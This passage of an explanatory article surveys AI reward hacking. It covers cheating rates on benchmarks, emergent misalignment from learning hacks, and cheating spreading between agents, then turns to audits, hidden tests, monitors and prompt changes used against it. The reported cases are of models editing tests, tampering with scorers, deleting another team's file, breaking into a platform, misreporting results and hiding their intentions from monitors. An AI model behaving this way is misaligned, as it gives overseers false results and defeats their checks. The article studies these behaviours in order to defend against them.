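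The benchmark has two versions. If the description requires an output of 4, the one-off version changes the test to require 5, while the conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires 5. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting version, but on only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of the one-off passes may be misunderstandings, since a model could take a single odd test for the behaviour the user wants. This explanation is much less plausible when two tests contradict each other.

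These rates show what a model does when honest work can't succeed, so they overstate how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. They still matter for ordinary benchmarks because those include tasks the model can't solve. A model that honestly solves 60% of a benchmark and passes half of the remaining tasks by cheating would score 80%. A low rate can also mean that a model isn't skilled enough to cheat. More capable models generally cheated more in these tests, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

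*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in ordinary terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can count the hacks. The model can still solve the tasks honestly.

### Counts on ordinary tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that a model hacked one task in 80% of attempts. In early 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero, who collects these figures, also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in one METR test that METR did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's abilities.

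Other tests give much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying the models did not reliably admit cheating when asked.

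The choice of tasks probably explains much of this range. Some models that behave well on the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* start hacking on harder versions. Comparisons of stronger and weaker models have also given conflicting results about which hack more. Developers therefore can't use a rate from someone else's benchmark to estimate the rate on their own training tasks.

An exploit can also extend well beyond the task. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

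### Rates in the newest models

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated much less in tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each model attempts each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

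| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates among the 20 tested. The order of those seven is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

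There are good reasons to doubt that the results mark the end of reward hacking, a possibility raised in TechRadar's coverage, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). One is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, but if the effect is general, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

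A model's cheating rate also differs between benchmarks. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on a benchmark that peralice's group is still developing, but the two tied on Gray Swan's benchmark. At first peralice mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for grader errors, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

Testing for exploitation is difficult partly because it can be unclear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which an earlier Astra model was told it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. A model trained to use tools could reasonably have thought the engine was allowed,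 but that doesn't justify its never mentioning the engine in its final reports.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit tests may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents such as articles and blog posts. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those hacks, and tested the model on unrelated tasks.

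According to Rogero's summary of the results, learning to hack drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats could have missed it. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, worked better. Faisal mentions an August 2026 study in which Anthropic again found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

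Replications with open models have found a weaker effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. When information about the hacks came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models didn't.

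The table shows the Olmo models trained on documents. The overall rate of misaligned behaviour is an average over six tests, and the last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
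| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the misalignment in Olmo 7B comes from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. To separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general, the researchers trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Misalignment was significantly higher than in those models for Olmo 32B, but the difference was less clear for Olmo 7B.

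The documents may be partly responsible for the misalignment. Anthropic had found that they did not raise misalignment on their own, but Golechha and colleagues found that they did in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also supports this possibility. Its model learned hacks through reinforcement learning alone and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

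Even the spread of hacking to similar tasks depends on the model. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The evidence that training on hacks can lead to more hacking is therefore fairly good, while the evidence for broader misbehaviour varies with the model and how it learned about the hacks.

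Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers who let agents share their work should probably delete detected cheats from the record as well as marking them rejected.

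### Auditing the training tasks

When a training task is broken, cheating can be the only way to earn reward. Suppose a task's tests contradict its description, so no honest answer passes, and the model hacks in 1% of attempts. A GRPO group of eight attempts then has about an 8% chance of containing a hack. Training would strongly reinforce that hack because no honest attempt in the group earns reward, and over many updates this could make a rare exploit common.

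A first check is to confirm that each task's grader passes a known correct solution and fails an empty submission. Zhong and colleagues used a similar check on their altered SWE-bench tasks, where both submissions should fail, and removed the 8.8% of one-off tasks and 3.4% of conflicting tasks that failed it. Tests that a language model writes or edits need this kind of check before they supply a reward.

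Developers can automate some of the search for subtler flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight flaws that recur in past incidents and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. It also introduces BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for exploitable flaws in a benchmark. This approach should also suit training tasks, which have the same kinds of grader. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluators need to check for loopholes too, because models may have learned to exploit them in training.

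An audit can miss exploits that nobody anticipated, so people also need to read some of the outputs that passed. If they read 100 passing outputs chosen at random and find no hacks, the true share of hacks is probably below 3%. A run with a million passing outputs could still contain up to 30,000 hacks.

### Hidden tests and repairs

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. This reduced cheating most in models like Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write code that exploited the visible tests. A developer could give the agent read-only tests to work with and use different, hidden tests to compute the reward.

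Hidden tests seem less useful for detecting hacks after the fact. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added little to an LLM judge, which was highly effective in clear cases. But a judge may miss a lot on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues' language model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the model. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

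Repairing a grader removes the reward for one exploit, but the model may learn another. When Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub actions during training, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero also describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to use the system. After a repair, it is probably safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared than to continue training a model that has already been rewarded for using it.

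Baker and colleagues (2025) found that if a model is penalised when a monitor detects exploits in its written reasoning, it can learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking. Such a monitor is more useful as a held-out measure, though it can still miss hacks because models don't always mention them. Golechha and colleagues found unmentioned hacks more often in runs with a strong KL penalty.

### Changing how the task is described

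Instructions can greatly affect how much a model cheats, especially if they give it an honest alternative. The table shows results for the conflicting version of ImpossibleBench.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
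| Option to flag a faulty task and stop | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag a faulty task and stop | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The flag went further by ending the attempt at once, so the agent didn't have to keep submitting answers to a task it couldn't solve. The flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered scores on the original tasks, so a developer who adds it to training should check that the model doesn't start flagging tasks it could solve.

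Telling a model not to cheat may do little to stop it. In METR's 2025 test, adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the hacking rate at 80%. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%. With 20 attempts per prompt, however, that would be a difference of only three attempts.

Inoculation prompting instead *permits* the hack during training. If the prompt forbids an exploit that still earns reward, training reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. A model that uses the exploit with permission is following instructions, and developers hope it won't cheat when later prompts don't give permission. The developer also learns where the graders are weak. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works, and cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain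 contexts.

The replication doesn't settle whether inoculation works in open models. The prompt that invited hacking gave the highest average misalignment rate, contrary to Anthropic's result, but Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Anthropic's model still misbehaved on complex tasks after its chats looked normal, so a developer who tries inoculation should test the trained model with ordinary prompts, on tasks as complex as the ones it will do in use.
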